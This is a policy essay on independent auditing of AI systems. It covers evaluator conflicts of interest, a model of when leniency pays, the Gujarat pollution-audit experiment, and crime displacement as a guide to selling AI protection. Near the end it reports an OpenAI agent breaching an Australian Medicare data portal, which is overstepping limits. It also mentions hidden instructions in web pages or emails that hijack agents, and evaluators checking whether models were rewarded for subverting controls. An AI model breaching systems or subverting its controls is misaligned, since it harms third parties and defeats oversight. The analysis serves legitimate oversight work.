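New York City requires some AI audits but does not license the auditors. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening candidates with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

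The auditor does a simple calculation, dividing each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool picks 40 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark and doesn't require an employer to drop a tool that scores badly.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers and found published audits from only 18 and notices to candidates from 13. These numbers are difficult to interpret because the law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement or outweigh other criteria, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool.

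The New York State Comptroller then examined how the city enforced the law and published the results in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools in two years. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

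New York City gave auditors an exact calculation to perform, but most employers in one study still published nothing, which complicates the case for setting standards first. Licensing the auditors would not have solved the problem either, because the city didn't know which employers needed an audit. Illinois has avoided this weakness by setting numerical thresholds and requiring large developers to file a statement with the state, which publishes a list of those that have filed.

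California is more exposed to this problem. AB 1405 provides for an investigation when somebody reports an auditor, but people harmed by a poor AI audit are even less likely to know about it than rejected job applicants are to know about a hiring tool. The comptroller's auditors found the missing cases by repeating the department's work. California's agency could similarly have a second auditor repeat a random sample of covered audits, though it might need new regulations or a new law to see the reports.

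## Conflicts of interest when the client pays

California's agency would have the most reason to repeat an audit if the first auditor stood to gain from pleasing the developer. Many auditors will, because under the California and Illinois laws a developer chooses its own auditor, normally pays it and can choose a different one next time.

A *conflict of interest* is a standing incentive to reach a judgement that the evidence doesn't support. People can have this incentive without acting on it, so a conflict doesn't prove bias and remains even when they have a record of honest work. METR, for example, relies on Anthropic for access to its models and internal documents, but in May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other things, METR thought Anthropic's survey of how staff used a model provided little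 evidence about the overall risk.

Incentives can also favour harsh evaluations. Anthropic is in early discussions about working with Hugging Face, which hosts models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic could gain if an evaluation made those models look dangerous. Leniency is the more common worry, because developers decide which evaluators get access to their systems.

Conflict-of-interest rules are partly a substitute for information. Readers of a published evaluation usually can't tell whether the testers stopped after two weeks because they were satisfied or because the developer was impatient, but they can more easily check who paid the testers.

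### Six forms

An evaluator that earns much of its income from one developer has a lot to lose by displeasing it. The fee for a single evaluation would hardly matter to a firm as large as Accenture, which earns tens of billions of dollars a year. But Accenture has other business with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Anthropic's models, and a harsh evaluation could damage that relationship.

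The best-known funding dispute in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, built it with OpenAI's money but didn't disclose this until 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 per cent. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had agreed only verbally not to train on them. Epoch conceded that it should have been more open. The following April, it tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and reported a score of about 10 per cent. The two versions of the model differed, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating, but Epoch's decision to publish the lower score suggests that it wasn't set on pleasing its funder.

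An evaluator may also have to judge its own work. In OpenAI's November pilot, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI researchers who will use its findings to improve safety. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought this seemed a lot like contract work. The work may be very useful, but if Goodfire later assessed the finished model, it would partly be assessing the results of its own debugging.

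Shares give an evaluator's staff a direct stake in a developer's success, and a developer can also own the evaluator. According to LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework*, OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo, which makes widely used open-source evaluation software. (LayerLens also sells evaluation tools, so it benefits when its rivals lose their independence.) Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm hoping for such an offer would have a strong reason to be agreeable, even before any sale.

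METR takes no money from AI companies, but it can't do its main work unless they give it access to their models. Lawrence Chan, who used to work there, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed both short testing windows and limited access to this. Some testers told Axios that they now had days with a model, down from weeks. Evaluators can also depend on companies for computing power. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a 2024 forum post, quotes METR acknowledging that companies had given it compute credits. Donations could replace the credits, but only OpenAI can provide access to its unreleased models.

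People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, as did Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. Former employees may sympathise with their old colleagues or bear a grudge against them. The prospect of moving in the other direction probably creates more pressure to be lenient, because a developer can pay a tester far more than a nonprofit does, and outsiders cannot see who is hoping for a job.

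Finally, a client's control over publication can mislead readers even when the evaluator judges the evidence correctly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to take much of the assessment on trust. Redaction isn't always so heavy. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), none of the four participating companies had made important redactions beyond those noted in the text.

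### When leniency pays

A short calculation shows which of these incentives a reform would change. Let *p* be the extra chance of losing the client after an honest bad report, and *V* the value of the future fees from that client. Let *q* be the chance that somebody catches a lenient report, and *F* the penalty if they do. An evaluator that cares only about money gains by being lenient when

*p* × *V* > *q* × *F*

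Suppose a developer is worth $500,000 a year to an evaluator for the next four years, so *V* is $2 million. A bad report would raise the chance of losing the client by 40 percentage points, so the expected cost of honesty is $800,000. A lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of being discovered, which would cost the evaluator $5 million in legal claims and lost business, so the expected penalty is $250,000. The evaluator can therefore expect to be $550,000 better off if it is lenient.

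| Change | What it does | Cost of honesty | Expected penalty | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | $800,000 | $250,000 | Yes |
| A public body assigns the evaluator | *p* falls to 10% | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| A term limit leaves one more year of fees | *V* falls to $500,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 | No |
| A second team repeats one audit in five | *q* rises to 20% | $800,000 | $1,000,000 | No |
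| The penalty doubles | *F* rises to $10 million | $800,000 | $500,000 | Yes |
| The evaluator must disclose its ties | *q* rises to 8% | $800,000 | $400,000 | Yes |
| The law bans pay tied to results | No change to any term | $800,000 | $250,000 | Yes |

The figures are invented, and different ones would give different answers, but they illustrate why heavier fines are a poor remedy when detection is rare. With a 5 per cent chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $16 million to make honesty the better choice. A small evaluator would go bankrupt before paying that much, so raising the fine beyond what it could pay would not deter it further.

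The calculation leaves out the money an evaluator saves by doing less work. If a thorough evaluation cost $300,000 more than a superficial one, the gain from leniency in the second row would rise from $200,000 to $500,000, and leniency would again be profitable. Assigning evaluators would then work only if there were also a way to catch those who skimped.

The formula also leaves out conscience. Many evaluators do this work because they fear what AI might do, even though some could earn much more at a developer, so they have a moral reason not to file a false report. For a nonprofit like METR, *V* has to stand for the value of future access, which is hard to estimate but clearly isn't zero.

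### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a package of such changes on a real audit market. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* describes their two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an annual audit, and the plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do it. Auditors needed relevant degrees and new certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for inaccurate reports. Yet auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). Even the average price of about 24,000 rupees was well below the cost of taking and analysing the samples, so many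 auditors evidently weren't taking them all. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and gave most of them only a formal review.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Half, chosen at random, came under new rules, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never audited that class of plant, so they weren't checking competitors.

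In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, while keeping average pay the same. The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. They found that auditors had falsely reported a reading within the legal limit in 29 per cent of audits at these plants. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because the regulator was more likely to notice a plant that appeared to comply by a wide margin. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points.

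Some firms in the study worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. These firms reported more truthfully at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was modest on average and concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

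The experiment made all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. It gave auditors an average of about 21,000 rupees more per audit, but doing the work properly added an estimated 26,000 rupees to their costs, so a firm that cared only about profit could have kept the increase and carried on as before. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. An auditor who faced no checks could take a bribe on top of the higher fee, and even with checks, a reputation for leniency would still have attracted business if clients had still chosen their auditors.

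The regulator was changing its rules in response to the findings, according to 3ie, a body that helped to fund the study.

### A market with few evaluators

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and more of them volunteered than the experiment could use. OpenAI's pilot involves four evaluators with different specialities. A body that assigned evaluators at random might send an expert on the inner workings of models to inspect a company's agent monitoring.

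Assignment can work even if only two evaluators are suitable for the job, because the client still loses its choice. The greater difficulty is that an AI developer controls the computers, documents and working day of any evaluator it lets in. An assigned evaluator who feared delays and missing files would still have a reason to please the developer. Assignment would therefore need to come with a legal right to the necessary material, which Illinois will give auditors from 2028.

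Central payment would be much easier to copy. A levy of 0.1 per cent of revenue would raise $500,000 a year from a developer at the Illinois threshold and far more from the largest ones. The body that managed this pool of money would gain some power over evaluators, but they wouldn't be inspecting it.

The back-checks would be hardest to copy. Two chemists who sample the same outlet should get similar numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Two honest evaluators could therefore easily disagree. Cutting evaluators' pay when their results differed from the checker's might teach them to guess the checker's results.

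Some parts of an AI evaluation could still be checked fairly. A second team could rerun tests on a stored copy of the same model, or compare the report with the records to see whether the first team left out a bad result. This would catch evaluators who skimped on the work or hid something, but not those with poor judgement. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute could fill the role of the engineering colleges, since they don't sell audits.

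Scarcity also makes penalties less credible. An agency that struck off one of four qualified evaluators would lose a quarter of its testing capacity, and the evaluators would know that. But if audits are compulsory, scarcity also protects strict evaluators, because a developer can't easily sack one when the others are busy. This lowers *p*. Evaluators wouldn't have that protection under a voluntary accord, because the developer could go without an audit.

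### What the rules change

Lawmakers have mostly banned the crudest incentives. SB 813 (text on GovBuddy) lets an independent verification organization charge the developer reasonable market rates but bars it from accepting payment that depends on the result. The organization could not accept an offer of $200,000 for any report and $400,000 for a clean one, but this rule would not stop a developer from paying $300,000 either way and replacing its auditor after a bad report.

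The state agency must also consider whether the developer controls the auditor, and its procedures for suspending auditors must cover conflicts of interest that impair independence. These requirements add only a little to *F* as long as an auditor can keep working after losing the designation.

In Illinois, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The ban presumably doesn't cover the audit fee, since otherwise auditors couldn't be paid. It should cover shareholdings, and would stop a developer from hiring an evaluator it owned. It might not cover an evaluator whose founders hoped to sell the firm to the developer the following year. It also doesn't make the client less valuable to the auditor, who has a regular income to protect because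 audits are required every year.

The European Union has stricter rules for auditors of online platforms. Its Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must commit not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. This makes it harder for auditors to review their own work or to trade a favourable report for a consulting contract. The Act also bans fees that depend on the result, and stops a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten consecutive years.

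In the model, an auditor paid $500,000 a year under a ten-year limit would still have $4.5 million in later fees to protect in its first year. Gujarat's experience suggests that even a short limit may do little by itself. The state already had a three-year limit when 29 per cent of audits contained false readings. The limit probably did little because a firm that lost one plant as a client could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

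Other standards rely on disclosure. AEF-1, a set of terms that the AI Evaluator Forum cites as an example for others, requires evaluators to disclose their conflicts. METR, Transluce and SecureBio adopted it early. Disclosure would have helped in the FrontierMath case, because the mathematicians could have refused to take part and readers could have treated the score with more caution. But even with disclosure, the client still chooses the evaluator, and the evaluator still stands to earn future fees from the client.

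Disclosing a conflict of interest can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the estimate was too high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose the incentive, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Readers of AI evaluations may have more expertise, but few would know how much to discount a result because of who paid for it.

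*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider set of safeguards. It would make disclosure of financial relationships compulsory, standardise contracts so that developers can't shop for a favourable auditor, and impose waiting periods on people who move between developers and auditors. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The contract and payment proposals come closest to what Gujarat did. The proposed ban on directly held shares, however, would apply only to lead auditors.

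Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the nonprofit board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies. This could raise both the chance that a lax auditor is exposed and the penalty it faces. Several of the authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would be subject to these rules but would also benefit from more demand for audits.

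### Evaluators inside the company

Embedding evaluators in a developer's offices lets them see more, but it also makes them more dependent on the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum's September 2026 open letter on embedded evaluators is meant to secure that access while limiting the dependence. Its signatories ask for the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. They also want companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

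Under the letter's terms, evaluators could speak directly to the company's board. The company could redact findings only for a limited time and only to protect a few interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Evaluators would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and would keep their funding after an unflattering report. The funding condition affects *p* × *V* most directly, but the letter doesn't specify who would provide the money.

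METR's recent work shows what better access can achieve. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and much other unpublished evidence. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models in mid-July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. An outsider who had read only the public version would have struggled to make that criticism convincingly.

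Critics think that evaluators this close to a company will come to share its outlook, a form of the capture that affects some regulators. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. It quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

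The six METR employees at Anthropic use the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but no law requires it to keep the team.

The argument about social ties is weaker as a prediction of what METR will write. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports twice in six months, which a thoroughly captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. But neither criticism did the company much harm. In May METR questioned the quality of an argument, and in November it agreed the risk was low. Nobody yet knows how METR would behave if it thought Anthropic should abandon a valuable model.

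Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks can't send those supervisors away, but legal authority hasn't always made them forceful. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to Goldman Sachs, where she secretly recorded her colleagues before the Fed dismissed her in 2012. Journalists published the recordings in 2014, and they appeared to show supervisors reluctant to press the bank. The Fed denied dismissing her for her findings, and a court threw out her lawsuit. If supervisors with legal powers can become too deferential, evaluators who stay by invitation are presumably at greater risk.

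The terms of each arrangement matter a good deal. According to a statement by Apollo Research that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning that was never written down, OpenAI can keep the story out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then say that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, so a careful reader would know that something was missing but not what it was.

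A company could reduce the risk of capture by rotating the people it hosts, though it would then have to train new ones. It could also give two evaluators overlapping work, so that each had reason to fear the other would report what it left out. The work overlaps a little in OpenAI's pilot, where METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest training run of one type and Apollo will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their controls.

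### The shortage of experts without ties

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to carry out audits. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act pointed out that most expertise in advanced AI safety is inside the companies that build it. The article predicts that the Act would help create an independent profession, as happened in financial auditing. That is plausible, but audits due in the next year or two need people who already have the skills. For example, if 100 people were able to lead an audit and 60 of them had worked for a developer in the past two years, a two-year waiting period would leave 40 for the whole industry.

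The shortage of qualified evaluators justifies some ties to developers much better than others. Former employees often know how a developer trains its models and where its records are likely to be incomplete, and no rule can exclude their loyalties without also excluding that knowledge. A shorter waiting period, or a ban on assessing one's former team, might be a reasonable compromise. But evaluators don't need shares in a developer to understand its models, and they don't lose expertise when a contract bans pay tied to results or limits what the client can redact.

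Restricting only lead auditors' shares would let a specialist who still holds stock from an old job advise the team while someone else signs the report. Former employees of a private company may have to wait for a chance to sell, so a ban covering the whole team could exclude people who would gladly give up their shares. But the lead auditor may not understand the specialist's work well enough to notice a lenient judgement. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations could pool their experts through subcontracting and consortia. A consortium could have a second specialist, without shares, review the first one's work.

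## Protection that goes to paying clients

An auditor with no conflicts of interest can still leave most people unprotected, because it examines only what its client asks it to examine. Similarly, a security guard looks after the shop that hired his firm and owes nothing to the shop next door. This hurts the shop next door if burglars target it instead, but not if they give up. Economists and criminologists have measured how thieves respond, and their results are a useful guide to who gains and who loses when companies sell protection against AI or give it to chosen partners.

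### Security as a club good

Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can keep people out and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A bodyguard is a *private good* because his employer can refuse to share him and he can't guard people in two cities at once. Street lighting is a *public good* because it helps everyone who walks past and nobody uses it up. A *club good* is available only to members, and one member's use leaves no less for the others, at least until the club gets crowded. For example, a patrol that guards 50 houses on a gated estate can guard a 51st at almost no extra cost, but the gate stops strangers from benefiting.

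The British criminologist Tim Hope applied this idea to security in 2000. He argued that better-off households avoid crime partly by living near one another in protected places, so that the price of a house includes a kind of membership fee. Adam Crawford later asked whether such clubs were "new enclosures", like the commons that landowners fenced off in England.

Some private security also protects people who don't pay for it. In 2013, residents of Lower Rockridge, a neighbourhood of Oakland, California, raised money online for a private patrol after an armed robbery at a carpool stop. The guards covered every street within the boundary equally, even streets where nobody had contributed (Fabbri and Klick, 2021, *The Ineffectiveness of ‘Observe and Report’ Patrols on Crime*). The patrol was therefore a public good within the neighbourhood, and residents could benefit without paying. Business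 improvement districts, such as those in Cape Town, prevent this free-riding by charging owners, including those who opposed the district.

Information is particularly easy to turn into a club good. A company can send a warning about a new attack to one more member at no extra cost, so only secrecy or a contract keeps outsiders from getting it.

### Three effects on outsiders

When some people buy protection, it can affect those who haven't paid in three ways. *Displacement* moves harm from a protected target to an unprotected one. A *spillover benefit* reduces harm to outsiders too, as when a thief who fears one guarded street also avoids the streets around it. *Withdrawal* is a slower and more political effect, in which people who have bought their own protection may become less willing to pay taxes for everyone else's.

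Displacement and spillover benefits distort the market in opposite directions. If an alarm sends burglars next door, it harms the neighbour, so people tend to buy too many alarms. If it makes the whole street safer, the buyer gets only part of the benefit, so people buy too few.

Cook and MacDonald, in *Public Safety Through Private Action* (2011), give a reason to expect displacement to be incomplete. The most lucrative targets tend to have the best protection, so a robber who can't rob a bank would earn much less from a travel agency and may decide robbery no longer pays. They cite a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention in which displacement was about as common as spillover benefits. When displacement occurred, it was usually smaller than the original reduction in crime.

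There is less evidence about withdrawal. Bayley and Shearing raised it as a danger, and Cook and MacDonald repeat the warning in a footnote without testing it. The business districts they studied in Los Angeles lobby the city for better policing, which isn't withdrawal but may draw public officers towards the areas that lobby best.

### Hidden and advertised car trackers

The clearest evidence on displacement comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter that helps police find a stolen car. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car showed whether it had one. A tracker therefore made car theft in general riskier for thieves, without making them less likely to choose the car that carried it.

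Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied car theft as Lojack trackers spread across American cities from 1986. After Lojack arrived, theft rates fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. Other things may have contributed to these declines, but Ayres and Levitt also estimated the effect of the trackers themselves and found it remarkably large even where only about 2 per cent of cars had one.

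So few trackers could matter because a garage that strips stolen cars handles many of them. If 2 per cent of a city's cars carry a tracker, a garage that strips 50 stolen cars a year has about a 64 per cent chance of receiving at least one tracked car, which would lead the police to it. At 100 cars a year, the chance is 87 per cent.

Starting in 2001, Ford fitted Lojack trackers to nine models in four Mexican states at no charge, and its dealers advertised this in the local media, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts of each model in each state before and after the trackers arrived, allowing for differences between models and for local trends.

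The risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars, which meant about 119 fewer thefts a year. The same models became 52 per cent more likely to be stolen in states without the programme, which meant about 22 extra thefts a year. This displacement cancelled 18 per cent of the reduction, leaving 97 fewer thefts a year overall. In the nearest states, within about 320 kilometres, the risk rose by 156 per cent. Thieves didn't clearly switch to other models, probably because they were supplying a market for particular spare parts.

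Ford charged the same price for a car throughout the country, so a buyer in a neighbouring state paid as much as a protected customer but received no tracker and faced more thieves.

The advertising mattered so much that owners who stopped paying for the tracking service probably kept most of their protection. After the first year, the service cost about $100 a year, and only 60 per cent of owners renewed. Thieves couldn't tell who had renewed, and the reduction in theft risk fell only from 51 to 44 per cent. Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known the service was optional.

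Attackers can avoid visible protection by choosing another target, but hidden protection makes every target risky because they can't tell which ones have it. Most of the benefit of hidden protection therefore goes to people other than the buyer. In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt estimated that American car owners received less than 10 per cent of the social benefit of their own hidden trackers. Too few people will buy such protection unless insurers or governments encourage them.

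### Patrols and business districts

Most studies of patrols haven't found that they displace crime as the Mexican trackers did, even though patrols are usually visible too. But these studies are less well suited to detecting displacement.

Cook and MacDonald examined 30 business improvement districts in Los Angeles using police records for 1,072 small neighbourhoods from 1994 to 2005. The districts opened in different years, so the researchers could compare changes in crime with the timing of each opening. A typical neighbourhood in a district had 28 fewer serious crimes a year than it would otherwise have had, a fall of 11 per cent. Robbery fell by 18 per cent. Arrests also fell, so the drop in crime wasn't simply the result of police arresting more people. Each extra $10,000 a year spent on security in a neighbourhood was associated with about three fewer crimes, while districts that spent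 nothing on security showed no clear reduction overall.

They also looked at the 243 nearest neighbourhoods outside the districts and found no significant change in crime. Their best estimate was a fall of about four crimes a year, but it was so imprecise that an increase of a dozen crimes in each neighbouring area would still roughly fit the data. Robbers could also have moved beyond these neighbourhoods. *The Privatization of Public Safety in Urban Neighborhoods* cites a separate study of Philadelphia's districts that also found little displacement into adjoining residential areas.

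The University of Pennsylvania pays for its own police force, which keeps at least 16 officers on patrol in part of Philadelphia. In *The Effect of Private Police on Crime*, John MacDonald, Jonathan Klick and Ben Grunwald compared city blocks just inside the patrol boundary with similar blocks just outside it. They estimated that the extra officers reduced crime by 43 to 73 per cent, depending on the type of crime. The comparison covered 2005 to 2010, according to CEBCP's *Neighborhood*.

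This design works well only if crime doesn't cross the boundary. Suppose each side has 100 crimes and the patrol pushes 20 of them from the protected side to the other. The protected side now has 80 and the other 120, so the protected side has a third less crime than the other although the total hasn't changed.

Heaton, Hunt and colleagues (2016) faced the same difficulty when they studied the University of Chicago's police in *The Short- and Long-Run Effects of Private Law Enforcement*. Blocks just outside the patrol area had 55 per cent more crime than those just inside, and 63 per cent more violent crime. When the researchers left out blocks within 50 metres of the boundary, the estimated gap shrank and became much less certain. Some crime gathering just outside the boundary could explain why the gap shrank, but so could chance.

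Heaton and colleagues also studied the university's extension of its patrols in 2001 and 2004. Crime in the newly covered blocks showed no measurable change for years. The researchers think offenders may have been slow to adjust to a permanent patrol. They found little sign that city police had cut back in response, and noted that residents were demanding more officers.

They concede that they can't rule out displacement, and add that a private force might not regard it as a failure. A city police chief gains nothing by moving robberies from one precinct to another, but a university that moves them off its patrol area gets what it paid for.

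Private patrols don't always work even for the people inside the patrolled area. Crime fell after unarmed guards began patrolling an Oakland neighbourhood, but Fabbri and Klick found that the effect disappeared within six months. They compared the neighbourhood with a weighted mix of other areas where crime had followed a similar path before the patrols began. The guards could do little except call the police, as any resident could, and thieves presumably learned this.

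### A hundred organisations

An example shows why a buyer of protection may never learn what it has bought. Suppose 100 organisations run similar computer systems and hackers break into each once a year on average. Thirty buy a service that stops every break-in. The table shows what happens if none, a third or all of the 30 prevented break-ins move to the other 70.

| Displacement | Break-ins at the 30 members | Break-ins at the 70 others | Total | Average for each non-member |
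|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone buys | 30 | 70 | 100 | 1.00 |
| None | 0 | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
| Partial (one third) | 0 | 80 | 80 | 1.14 |
| Full | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.43 |

Members have the same experience in the last three rows. The vendor could truthfully advertise that no member had suffered a break-in, even if it had prevented no crime. Only someone with records from non-members could tell whether it had.

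Non-members also face growing pressure to join. If 90 organisations bought the service and all the break-ins they avoided shifted to non-members, the remaining ten would suffer ten break-ins each. Gonzalez-Navarro makes the related point that protecting one area may increase demand for vendors' services in the next.

The total harm depends on who suffers the break-ins as well as how many there are. If a small clinic suffers twice as much from a break-in as a large company with its own security staff, displacing more than half of the members' break-ins onto such clinics leaves society worse off than before anyone bought protection. If the members are banks and power companies whose failures would hurt millions of people, even full displacement could be an improvement.

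### Monitoring and shared warnings

A company that runs AI agents can buy monitoring to protect outsiders or to protect itself. A monitor that stops an agent from damaging other people's systems helps strangers who have paid nothing, even if it deters no one. But the company has less reason to pay for that than for a monitor that stops the agent from wasting the company's own money.

A monitor can also protect the agent from outsiders, who may hide instructions in a web page or an email to take control of it. An attacker whose trick fails against one company's agent can try it on another's, so the monitoring could shift harm to other companies. The risk is greater if the vendor publishes a list of its clients, as software companies often do.

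Some existing defences are closer to the hidden trackers. Security teams plant fake passwords in their files, which raise an alarm when somebody uses them. An intruder can't tell which passwords are fake or which companies have planted them. If enough companies used such traps, breaking into any company would become riskier.

Displacement is harder to predict for AI than for cars because software can copy itself. If a thief has time to steal only one car in an evening, protecting that car frees him to steal another. An automated attacker may try every target at once, in which case protecting 30 of 100 organisations makes little difference to the other 70. Displacement returns when part of the attack, such as negotiating a ransom, needs scarce human time.

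Banks, hospitals and power companies also share warnings about attacks through industry bodies, which usually charge a fee. Many use a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol to show how far recipients may pass a warning on. Red restricts it to the people who received it, amber mostly to their own organisations, and green to a wider community, while clear lets them publish it. The sender's choice of label can therefore determine whether a warning is available only to members or to everyone.

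The Frontier Model Forum is a similar club for the largest AI developers, whose members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. A developer outside the club may hear later, or never, about a method of getting past a model's safeguards, and attackers may turn to its models once members have fixed their own. Publishing everything would help attackers too. A club could reduce the harm by privately telling affected non-members, but it would need an incentive to do so.

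### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government didn't hear about it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

A delay like this can happen because the company running the agent doesn't notice what it has done, or because the company notices and says nothing. Better monitoring would help only with the first problem, because a monitor normally alerts the client, who then decides whether anyone else should know.

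Warning the victim takes almost no effort, and a victim who hears early can change passwords, check its records and look for other damage. But the company bears the embarrassment and any legal claims that follow. Ordinary breach rules don't fully solve this. Australian law requires organisations that hold personal information to notify people about serious breaches, but an organisation can't do so until it knows a breach has happened.

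A monitoring contract could require the client to warn, within, say, three days, any outsider its agents had harmed. Clients have little reason to ask for this clause, so a regulator or an insurer would probably have to push for it. The prime minister could at least make the incident front-page news, but a dental clinic in the same position would have much less chance of getting an explanation.

### Project Glasswing

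Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-known attempt to give a few organisations a powerful AI model before everyone else. In April 2026 the company offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, to partners that would use it to secure their own code. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations received access.

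Anthropic's vetting was a bigger barrier to joining than money. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The model's listed price was $25 for each million tokens (fragments of text) it reads and $125 for each million it writes. By November, the prices for a successor, Mythos 5.2, had fallen to $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. A small company that could afford the model still couldn't use it without passing the vetting.

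Quartz (2026) reported that partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic changed the rules to let partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, software maintainers and the public, provided they followed normal standards for disclosing flaws. Partners could decide whether to share. An Anthropic spokeswoman said that partners had asked for the original confidentiality, according to Tech Brew. Partners may well prefer secrecy, since a published flaw can embarrass the company that wrote the code.

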